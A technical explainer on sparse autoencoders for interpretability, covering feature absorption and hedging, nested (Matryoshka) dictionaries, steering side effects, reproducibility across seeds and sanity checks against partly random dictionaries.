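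This creates a new risk that the model will reach the same output through different computations. Its activations in later layers did differ from the originals much more than with an ordinary autoencoder. Another version of the method added a penalty for these differences to the loss. At layer 6 of GPT-2, this version used an average of 37 active latents per token, compared with 69 for an ordinary autoencoder, and reduced the accuracy of the model's predictions slightly less. It took two to three and a half times as long to train.

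An ordinary autoencoder can learn many latents that share a geometric property but no obvious theme. When the researchers mapped the directions of both dictionaries at layer 10, one region contained 593 such latents from the ordinary autoencoder and only two latents from the end-to-end version with the extra penalty. The 593 latents all pointed partly away from the direction in which the activations vary most. Activations have extreme values along this direction at the first token of a text, and smaller outliers at the markers between texts.

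To test whether the model uses this direction, Braun and colleagues replaced its value at every later position with a value from a different text. The model's output barely changed (a KL divergence of 0.01), and it changed less than for any of the other 29 leading directions of variation. The end-to-end autoencoder reproduced the direction well at the first token (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly elsewhere (0.262), so it kept the information mainly where it might matter. Some of the 593 latents were interpretable on their own, so checking whether latents had plausible descriptions would not have revealed the problem.

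### Patches, channels and mixed neurons

The same algorithm works on images. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token, so an autoencoder can learn from patch activations as it does from word activations. In a convolutional network, the activation at each position in a layer consists of one number per channel (type of neuron).

Another approach starts from a polysemantic neuron and tries to separate its meanings. In 2024, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, in *PURE*, did this by examining what had caused the neuron to fire. For a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, they took the 100 images that most strongly activated the neuron. For each image, they calculated how much each neuron i in the layer below had contributed to the activation A_k of neuron k:

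R_i = A_i × ∂A_k/∂A_i.

The method then groups images with similar patterns of contributions. For example, one neuron responded to both mazes and shaggy dogs, and the method separated the two because different neurons in the layer below were responsible for each response. It assigns a new image to the group whose pattern is most similar to the image's own.

Grouping images by the activations of the neuron's own layer worked less well, because these also reflect everything else in the picture. Two images with vegetation on the horizon may produce very different activations if one also contains an aeroplane. However, the researchers measured success by using another vision model to compare the images in each group, without asking people. They also had to choose the number of groups. The resulting "virtual" neurons are only labels for the original neuron's activity, so nobody can switch one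 off separately.

ELUDe (explicit, lossless, unsupervised disentanglement) splits neurons in the network itself. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics lists the method under that name, and *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) presents it under a newer one. The method also groups the examples that activate a neuron most strongly by their causes, measured as each incoming weight times the value it multiplies, but it finds the number of groups automatically. It then replaces the neuron with one subunit per group. If an input from the previous layer contributes mainly to one group, that group's subunit receives the whole weight. If no group or set of groups clearly dominates, all the subunits receive equal shares.

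For example, suppose a neuron has incoming weights (2, 3, 1) and no bias. The first input drives its response to dogs, the second drives its response to oceans, and the third contributes equally to both. Splitting the neuron gives a dog subunit with weights (2, 0, 0.5) and an ocean subunit with weights (0, 3, 0.5). On the input (1, 0, 2), the subunits give 3 and 1, which add up to the original neuron's value of 4. The same is true for every input, because the subunits' weights add up to the original weights. The network then applies its nonlinear function to the sum, so its output does not change.

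Bağcı and colleagues compared the method with several kinds of autoencoder on DINOv2, a vision transformer. They scored each unit by how similar the images that activated it most were in the model's own representation. The original neurons scored 36, TopK latents 48 and the new subunits 65. TopK reconstructions lowered classification accuracy from 84.3% to 82.2%, while the subunits preserved it. JumpReLU latents reconstructed the activations almost perfectly but scored only 23 for similarity. A panel of vision-language models also judged coherence and ranked the new method second, behind an older technique called semi-NMF.

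The guarantee that the model's function stays the same doesn't show that the subunits match features, because any division of the weights that adds up to the original, even a random one, preserves the function. The evidence that they match comes from the coherence scores and an experiment on image captions. In the experiment, suppressing the subunits for an object such as a cake removed it from the caption and, at several strengths of intervention, preserved more of the other objects than the autoencoders did. The method gives up sparsity, since most subunits are active at once, and some subunits have negative values. It also splits each neuron separately, so a feature that many neurons share can appear as a subunit of each.

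### The researcher's choices

Two researchers can apply the same algorithm to the same model and get very different latents, because each must choose which part of the model to examine, how many latents to allow, how sparse the code should be and what data to use.

The layer determines which features are available. In the Pythia experiments, neurons in early layers helped to recognise particular compound words, while those in middle layers responded to whole contexts such as French. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected abstract features there. They used the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute. Gemma Scope, a public collection, has dictionaries for three places in every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, so users can compare layers without training their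 own.

Wider dictionaries tend to have more specific latents. In the smallest dictionary trained on Claude, one latent responds to popular tourist attractions, including the Golden Gate Bridge and the Eiffel Tower, while the largest has a latent for the bridge alone. Adding latents usually improves reconstruction, but with diminishing returns. At layer 6 of GPT-2, Braun and colleagues found little improvement beyond about 60 latents per dimension, although the number of working latents continued to grow. A dictionary's size therefore reflects the researcher's budget more than the number of features in the model.

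Stricter sparsity makes each activation easier to read but encourages latents that combine properties. For example, a dictionary with separate latents for "bug" and "Python" needs both to represent faulty Python code, while a dictionary with a latent for "bug in Python" needs only that one. If too many latents can be active at once, training puts no pressure on the dictionary to find distinctive directions. Shi and colleagues note that TopK dictionaries come to resemble principal components, the main directions of variation, as the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions.

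The training data determine which properties vary enough to get their own latent. On the GPT-2 task about who receives something, autoencoders trained on sentences of this kind performed almost as well as the dictionary of mean differences. Those trained on general text did worse on every test, though the researchers had also tuned them less. A specialised dictionary may therefore be better for a known task, but its latents can reflect peculiarities of a narrow set of sentences rather than features of the model.

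The features extracted also depend on the length of text used in training. Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents on a Qwen model, using either single tokens or average activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They counted a latent as high-level if at least six of ten strong examples shared a meaning that no fixed phrase or punctuation mark could explain. By this measure, 34.8% of passage-level latents were high-level, compared with 17.2% of token-level latents. With cue words such as "wait" removed, passage-level latents still detected 66% of the cases in which a model abandoned one line of reasoning and tried another, while token-level latents detected fewer than 5%. However, because a passage-level latent averages over many tokens, it cannot show which word carried the property, so it would be poorly suited to finding a misspelled variable in a line of code.

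## Do the extracted features vary independently?

Sparsity helps researchers identify features, but it can also lead a dictionary to merge features that the network represents separately. Suppose a layer stores "red" along (1, 0) and "triangle" along (0, 1), each with strength 1 when present, so that a red triangle has the activation (1, 1). With one latent for each feature, both latents have strength 1 and the L1 penalty is 2. A single "red triangle" latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) reproduces the same activation at strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so they differ only in the penalty, which is lower for the merged latent. A limit on the number of active latents also favours the merged latent, as it did for "bug in Python".

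The benefit of merging depends on how often the features occur together. A "red triangle" latent saves 0.59 on each picture of a red triangle and nothing on other pictures. If 10% of pictures contain something red and 10% contain a triangle, independently, then 1% show both, and the average saving is 0.006 per picture. If 8% show both, the average saving rises to 0.047. Since a dictionary has a limited number of latents, training tends to assign them to the most common combinations. Given enough latents, however, even independent features are worth merging. A dictionary could describe ten colours and ten shapes with 20 latents, two of them active per picture, or with 100 latents, one active per picture.

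Researchers cannot use a "red triangle" latent to remove the colour and keep the shape, but they can sometimes split such a latent into parts after training. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes earlier work in which researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. The second autoencoder split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

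### Splitting and absorption

Splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones. For example, separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks may replace a single latent for punctuation marks. This can be harmless, because the specific latents can sometimes be used together in place of the general one. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L", which can be combined to detect tokens that start with either.

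But splitting does not show that the network makes the finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and others in which the data consist of only two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions. For a wide range of penalty weights, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents still had a lower total loss than the best dictionary with two latents.

Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a general latent stays silent on some inputs because a more specific latent has taken over its contribution. Suppose a layer stores "starts with S" along (1, 0) and "is the word *short*" along (0, 1). The word "sand" then has the activation (1, 0). Since "short" always starts with S, its activation is (1, 1). Two dictionaries reproduce both words exactly:

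| Dictionary | Encoder directions | Decoder directions | Strengths on "sand" | Strengths on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Absorbing | (1, −1) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

In the second dictionary, the "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short", and the "short" latent supplies both parts of the activation. The penalty on "short" falls from 2 to 1, or to 1.41 if every decoder direction must have length 1, as with the red triangle. Shi and colleagues point out that the penalty falls steadily along a family of dictionaries between these two, though this doesn't prove that training always ends with absorption.

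In a small experiment, Chanin and colleagues tested an autoencoder with four latents on four features. When the features fired independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could fire only if another did, the latent for the second, more general feature stopped firing when the first was present. The autoencoder still recovered the two unrelated features correctly.

A dictionary with feature absorption can pass the usual checks. The "starts with S" latent still has perfect specificity, and its strongest examples look right. Only its sensitivity is reduced, because it fails to activate on some tokens that start with S, and its label doesn't help predict which ones.

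### The first-letter test

Spelling makes a convenient test because researchers know the first letter of every word, and so does the model. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and then asked for the first letter of another word. They measured absorption as follows:

1. For each letter, train a probe on the residual stream at the word's token.
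2. Find the latents that track the letter, starting with the best one and adding others only if they clearly improve the prediction. This keeps ordinary splitting, as with "l" and "L", from counting as absorption.
3. Find the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all these latents are silent.
4. Remove each active latent in turn, and measure how much the model's preference for the correct letter falls. Count a case of absorption if one latent has a much larger effect than any other and its direction overlaps with the probe's.

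The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

In one dictionary, latent 6510 detected words starting with S quite well but did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction overlapped with that of a probe for "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as latent 6510's did, but it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the spelling. When the researchers first took the probe's direction out of latent 1085, removing the rest had no significant effect, so the model was using the "starts with S" component that the latent had absorbed.

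Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Average rates reached about 0.35 and were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. The method probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases in which several latents share the missing contribution or the general latent fires only weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to a later token. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders, avoids this limit by comparing the latents' contributions along the probe's direction instead of removing them. Most of the evidence still concerns spelling, although Dalili and Mahdavi have extended the test to families of concepts.

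### Why a smaller dictionary is not the answer

Narrower dictionaries reduce absorption, but a dictionary with too few latents can mix features together. Suppose a layer stores "punctuation mark" along (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the mark is a comma. A text contains 10 commas and 30 other punctuation marks, and the dictionary has only one latent. If the latent's direction is (1, 0), it reproduces the other marks exactly but misses the (0, 1) component of each comma, for a total squared error of 10. Tilting the direction to (0.96, 0.29) slightly worsens the reconstruction of the other marks but improves the commas by more, so the total falls to about 7. The latent then represents mostly punctuation, but also part of the comma feature.

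Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and requires only a correlation between features, unlike absorption, which comes from the sparsity penalty and requires one feature to imply another. If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. When the researchers gave the dictionary one latent for each of two correlated features, neither of which implied the other, it learned both correctly.

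To look for hedging in language models, researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new one's. They subtracted the shift expected by chance and compared dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 or fewer latents, but every dictionary showed some.

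Shi and colleagues add that a latent mixing several features is an error only if the network represents those features separately. If the network itself merges them, the dictionary describes the network correctly.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders try to learn general and specific latents together. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Its first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the whole dictionary. The loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors:

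‖h − ĥ_2048‖² + ‖h − ĥ_6144‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ_65536‖²,

plus a term that keeps latents from dying. BatchTopK controls the sparsity.

The nesting penalizes absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later. If the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short", the first reconstruction lacks the information that the word starts with S, because the later latent can't contribute to it.

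With an average of 40 active latents, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the ordinary one needed three. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary had a latent for female words that fired on "Lily". In a larger ordinary dictionary, the name had its own latent and the female-words latent no longer fired on it. A nested dictionary had a specific latent for "Lily" and kept a general one that also fired on the name.

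These gains had modest drawbacks. The reconstruction explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. The latents scored about the same as those of the ordinary dictionary on an automatic test of interpretability.

Bussmann and colleagues also tested whether removing latents affects only the intended concept. In one test, they trained a profession classifier on data in which, for example, all the nurses were women. They removed the latents for gender and checked whether the classifier's accuracy improved. In the other, they removed the latents for one class and compared the effect on that class's probe and on probes for other classes. Nested dictionaries did considerably better on both tests.

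These scores deserve less weight than the absorption rates, however. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) repeated both tests on one dictionary, changing only the random seed. The second score varied by 16–39% when the test removed only a few latents. When the test removed 500 latents, both scores got worse as an autoencoder trained for longer, which suggests they do not measure quality well.

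The nested design also reintroduces hedging, since its first 2,048 latents act as a narrow dictionary. Chanin and colleagues found in *Feature Hedging* that adjusting the weights of the nested losses gave a better balance but did not eliminate either problem. Because the design imposes a hierarchy, finding general and specific latents does not show that the model organises its features that way. Even so, the design has become common. Gemma Scope 2, the public collection for the Gemma 3 models, uses a Matryoshka loss, as *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes.

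### Changing one attribute and keeping the rest

Absorption tests compare latents with labels, but testing causal independence requires an intervention. *RAVEL* (2024) introduced a benchmark for language models based on such interventions. Suppose researchers think that certain latents represent the city's country when a model processes the name "Paris". They replace the values of these latents with those from a prompt about Tokyo. If the latents represent only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still answer that its residents speak French.

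The benchmark tests both parts of this prediction. The Cause score measures how well the intervention changes the target attribute, the Isolate score measures how well the other attributes stay the same, and the Disentangle score is a weighted average of the two. Because the inserted values come from real inputs, the test avoids pushing a latent far beyond its normal range. But a perfect score may be impossible. If a model computes the continent from the country, changing Paris's country to one in Asia will also change its continent, whatever dictionary the researchers use. A low score can therefore result from the network rather than the method. Interpreting a high score also requires comparing it with the score of a random dictionary.

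Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) looked for side effects of steering in a larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers steered 29 latents related to social bias and politics, and measured the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Steering strengths between −5 and 5 on their scale reduced the model's general knowledge only a little, but its accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

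Within the range, raising a latent that fires on discussions of gender bias increased the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A latent for opposition to abortion increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent specifically about immigration changed it by only 3.9%. A latent for considering multiple perspectives had a broad but desirable effect, tending to lower all nine bias scores, including the age-bias score by 17%.

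Anthropic had chosen the latents by the texts that activated them, and those texts do not necessarily predict the latents' effects on the output. But the dictionary may not cause all the side effects. In a small comparison, prompting the model to change its answers had side effects of similar size. Attitudes to abortion and immigration are correlated in training text, so the model itself may not treat them as independent.

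### Four concepts in one sentence

Mueller and colleagues tested independence in a simpler setting, where they knew every relevant property and could control the correlations. Their study first appeared in December 2025 and was published at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, in 2026. They used a set of grammar rules to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with labels for four concepts:

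- voice: active or passive
- tense: past or present
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
- domain: news, science, fantasy or other

For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present-tense, positive and about science. In some versions of the training data, the researchers repeated sentences so that two values, such as "positive" and "science", occurred together more often. The test sentences had no such correlation.

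They then trained several kinds of autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, including one that learns from differences between pairs of inputs, and compared them with supervised probes.

The first measure, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), shows whether each concept has a latent that tracks it. For every value, such as "positive", the researchers found the latent most correlated with it, and they averaged these correlations over the concepts. Probes scored well above the autoencoders until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached 0.9. Their scores were steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined. Autoencoders trained on the generated sentences did about as well as public ones trained on much more varied text.

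To find out why the autoencoders scored lower, Mueller and colleagues used a set of measures called DCI-ES. Its four relevant parts ask:

- Disentanglement: does each latent help to predict only one concept?
- Completeness: is each concept concentrated in one latent?
- Informativeness: can a classifier predict the concept from the latents at all?
- Explicitness: is a simple classifier enough?

The first two depend on how evenly importance is spread. If P_j is the share of a latent's importance that belongs to concept j, its disentanglement is

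1 + P_1 log P_1 + P_2 log P_2 + …,

with logarithms to the base of the number of concepts. With four concepts, a latent that matters for only one scores 1, a latent that matters equally for two scores 0.5, and a latent that matters equally for all four scores 0. Completeness applies the same formula to a concept's importance across latents.

All the autoencoders scored highly on every measure except completeness. Most latents tracked one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. A probe's predictions generally stopped improving after it had about ten latents to use. This suggests that steering a latent might affect its concept only weakly, but should not affect other concepts.

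### What happened when they steered

The researchers took the latent most correlated with each value, set it to five times its maximum, and used probes at the final layer to measure the effect on every concept. They added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back, so that only the steering could change the result. They calculated two ratios:

selectivity = (effect of a latent on its own value) / (sum of its effects on other concepts)

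independence = (effect on a value from its own latent) / (sum of effects on it from other concepts' latents)

All effects count as positive, whichever direction they go, and other values of the same concept are left out, since making a sentence more positive has to make it less negative. The averages were as follows, with the best result for any single latent or value in brackets:

| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia selectivity | Pythia independence | Gemma selectivity | Gemma independence |
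|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.24 (0.49) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.29 (0.52) | 0.23 (0.62) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.43 (0.65) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.67 (0.85) | 0.76 (1.25) |
| Paired differences | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.50 (1.67) |
| Paired differences | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.36 (0.83) | 0.72 (1.21) |

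Steering usually moved the intended concept in the right direction, but it also moved several others. A selectivity of 0.45 means that the side effects add up to more than twice the intended effect. Because that sum covers seven to nine values, the average side effect is only about a quarter to a third of the intended one, but this is still far from independent control. Selectivity did not consistently fall when the training data were more correlated, so those correlations do not explain the entanglement.

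Mueller and colleagues then steered two latents together. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case. Suppose one latent raises "science" by 3 and "positive" by 1, while another raises "science" by 1 and "positive" by 3. Together they raise both by 4. The effects add up perfectly even though each latent changes both concepts, so showing that two latents don't interact doesn't show that their effects are independent.

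The steering was much stronger than the latents' normal activity, and the final-layer probes are only a proxy for the text the model would write. The ReLU autoencoders were hardly sparse, with roughly half their latents active at a time, so their results are weak evidence about ordinary dictionaries. The TopK autoencoders were much sparser and still had substantial side effects. The researchers suggest that the latents that detect a concept in the input may differ from those that control it in the output, as Arad and others had found. If so, choosing latents by their correlation with the input would often select the wrong ones for steering.

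### Is an elephant more than its attributes?

All these tests depend on a list of properties that ought to vary independently, but there may be more than one reasonable list. For example, a network might represent 1,000 animals using 50 attributes, such as size, habitat and furriness, each with its own direction perpendicular to the others. The direction for "elephant" would then be a combination of attribute directions, such as those for large, grey and not very furry. It is unclear whether the list should include "elephant" as a feature of its own or only the attributes that make it up.

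The answer affects which circuits (the parts of the network that carry out particular computations) look simple. A circuit that recalls facts about elephants reads the activation along the elephant direction, which takes one connection in a dictionary of animals but 50 in a dictionary of attributes. A circuit that determines whether something fits through a door reads the size direction, which it may also use for furniture. This takes one connection in a dictionary of attributes but up to 1,000 small ones in a dictionary of animals, one for each animal.

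A dictionary can't solve this by including both the animal and the attribute latents, because each set already adds up to the whole activation. Halving all the strengths would make the total correct, but the elephant circuit would then appear to get half its input from the elephant latent and half from 50 attribute latents. Although each circuit reads a single direction, no single decomposition of the activation makes both the animal and the attribute circuits look simple.

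A sparse autoencoder will tend to learn latents for the animals rather than the attributes. If the elephant direction has length 1 and uses all 50 attributes equally, each attribute has a strength of about 0.14, so the total L1 penalty is about 7.1, compared with 1 for a single elephant latent.

One objection is that a real concept of an elephant should survive changes to its attributes, since people can imagine a tiny pink one. The concept partly survives in this network, where reversing the size attribute reduces the reading along the elephant direction only from 1 to 0.96, but reversing 25 attributes reduces it to 0. A network that still recognised the elephant after these changes would need an "elephant" direction independent of the attributes. A dictionary could then include that direction alongside the attributes, but the original difficulty would remain if some circuits also responded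 to the usual combination of attributes.

In both the elephant and red triangle examples, one latent gives a sparser description than several. Merging is reasonable for the elephant because a later circuit uses that particular combination of features. If later neurons use only colour and shape separately, the "red triangle" latent is a product of the sparsity penalty. The activations can look identical in both cases, so distinguishing the two requires evidence about how later layers use them.

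## How can one tell a feature of the network from a product of the method?

Like the "red triangle" latent, any latent might be only a product of the sparsity penalty. The first step in resolving this doubt is to state exactly what one is claiming.

### Six claims about one latent

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that researchers make about a feature, each of which needs its own evidence. The table applies them to the latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on errors in code.

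| Claim | Meaning | Test for the code-error latent |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | Some decoder predicts the property from the activation better than a guess made without it | Train a probe to separate faulty from sound programs, and compare it with always giving the more common answer |
| Readable | A decoder of a stated type recovers the property to a stated accuracy | Measure R² for the latent on programs with and without bugs |
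| Identified | The method has recovered the property's own direction | Compare the latent's direction with a known one, or with those from other training runs |
| Substitutable | The model behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation | Run the model on the reconstruction and check that it still responds to bugs |
| Causally used | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Remove or steer the latent, and follow the effect through later layers to the output |
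| Mechanistically faithful | The explanation predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to | Predict what the model will do after a new combination of edits, then try it |

The first two claims can come apart even for a latent with an excellent label. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 programs contained a bug, and a latent fired on 40 programs, 36 of them buggy. If we report a bug whenever the latent fires, we raise 4 false alarms and miss 64 bugs, so the mean squared error is 0.068. The variance of the property is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which gives

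R² = 1 − 0.068/0.09 ≈ 0.24.

The latent shows that the layer encodes bugs, but nobody could read them accurately from this latent alone.

The claims are not ordered so that each implies the next. A property may be readable even when its direction is not identified, and a reconstruction may preserve the model's output but change the computation that produces it. Substitutability is also a property of the whole reconstruction, so a successful substitution cannot be credited to any single latent.

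The best evidence about the code-error latent is for causal use. Forcing it up or down changed the output in line with its label. Those experiments measured only the output, so they don't show how the change passed through the network. They also do little to show whether the latent points in the same direction the network itself uses for errors. If the two directions were 30 degrees apart, 87% of each push would still go along the network's direction (cos 30° ≈ 0.87), and steering would probably work.

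### Training the dictionary again

Identification is hard to test because nobody knows the true directions in a trained network. But researchers can train a dictionary several times, changing only the random seed that sets its starting weights, and check whether the same latents reappear.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared dictionaries trained on the same data for each of three language models. Latents come in no fixed order, so they matched each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other, using the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two directions). They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7, which corresponds to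 an angle of at most about 45 degrees. This threshold is well above chance, since two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.03.

Two dictionaries with 131,000 latents for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, two dictionaries with 33,000 latents shared 42%. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight.

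Latents without a match in the second dictionary were harder to describe on average, but some had accurate descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activations well, but the most similar latent in the second dictionary responded to something else. An accurate description is therefore poor evidence that another run would find the same latent.

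How much dictionaries agree depends on the method. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Reusing a seed can also create agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that every dictionary in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed, which probably helped another group align latents from neighbouring layers.

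In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the latents that do not reappear from one training run to the next. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent of one dictionary had a close match in the others. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. This rate is far higher than for Llama, but the model and dictionary were smaller, and a match required only similar decoder directions.

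The unstable latents had less effect on the model. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate for the difference in firing rates, the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, and the reconstruction and the model's predictions still worsened much less. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. Stable latents more often responded to whole phrases.

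Yet unstable latents from different runs occupied much the same region of activation space. For a circular feature, for example, one run might cover the circle's plane with latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest latents from the two runs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as shared, even though both sets span the same plane. The plane would then be a feature of the network, while the directions of the individual latents would be a product of the dictionary's training.

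This explanation probably covers only part of the disagreement. The unstable latents occupied a region with an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's, compared with 80% for stable latents. Finding such a large region twice is much weaker agreement than finding the same direction twice.

Some researchers have tried to make autoencoders trained from different seeds learn the same latents. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared size of the autoencoder's weights. In TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the proportion of live latents shared between seeds from under 2% to about 35%. It also eliminated about 90% of the latents, and with 40 active per token, only 1,699 of 16,384 remained live. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the percentage, from at most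 about 330 to about 600. They suspect that much of the benefit came from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary dictionary of that size to check.

Steering also seemed to improve, with the success rate rising from 6.3% to 13.0%. But the second figure excludes 115 of the 300 latents sampled, for which the researchers had no valid description. If those were counted as failures, the rate would be 8%.

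More training data has a clearer effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million, so reconstruction error can level off while most latents are still changing. These figures show convergence towards one dictionary, which may itself be wrong. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data eventually brings dictionaries into agreement, but the proof assumes that the features are identifiable.

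### Dictionaries that are partly random

A high score is evidence of learned features only if a dictionary that could not have learned them scores lower. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three such controls, mainly for Gemma-2-2B:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents have random directions that never change, and only the encoder learns which inputs activate them.
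- With a frozen encoder, each latent reads the activation along a random direction, and only its threshold and decoder direction can change.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start at random and may move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they started.

The table gives average results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active per token. The third column is the accuracy of a classifier that recognises a concept from a single latent, where guessing would give 0.5. The last column is the combined score on RAVEL, the attribute-editing test described earlier.

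| Dictionary | Variance explained | Accuracy from one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully trained dictionary scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, and the soft-frozen one scored about 0.87. Only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 when the encoder was frozen.

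The near-ties mostly involve the soft-frozen decoder, which isn't fully random because training can still move each latent, as long as it keeps a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Suppose a latent starts along w, and the network stores a feature along f, perpendicular to w. Training can move the latent to 0.8w + 0.6f, which has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a latent under this limit has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but partial alignment may be enough to edit a model.

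Scores under a stricter limit are harder to attribute to learning. When each latent had to keep a similarity of 0.95 with its starting direction, the learned part could be at most 0.31, yet the RAVEL score fell only to 0.68 and the one-latent accuracy to 0.64. In a later layer, the RAVEL scores barely differed, at 0.51 for the fully trained dictionary and at least 0.49 for every control.

The interpretability result is simpler to explain, because automated labels describe when a latent fires. That depends on the encoder, which trained freely in both decoder controls. A latent can therefore learn to fire on a recognisable property while writing along a mostly random direction. Its label may be correct, but it isn't evidence that the direction belongs to the network. The one-latent test has a different weakness, because it picks the best latent for each concept out of tens of thousands, and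 some will match by chance, as Korznikov and colleagues point out.

Another control is to randomise the network's weights. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and others, who trained sparse autoencoders on randomised transformers and still obtained latents with plausible automatic labels. Many properties can be read even from an untrained network, so a latent can track a property that the network never learned to use.

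*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) introduces a test in which training clearly matters. In the test, GPT-2 has to work out who receives something. If Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, the model should name Mary. To change the recipient, the test replaces one latent in the activation with one from the activation for a sentence with a different name. It uses the pair of latents that brings the first activation closest to the second. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same word as it does when the whole second activation is substituted for the first.

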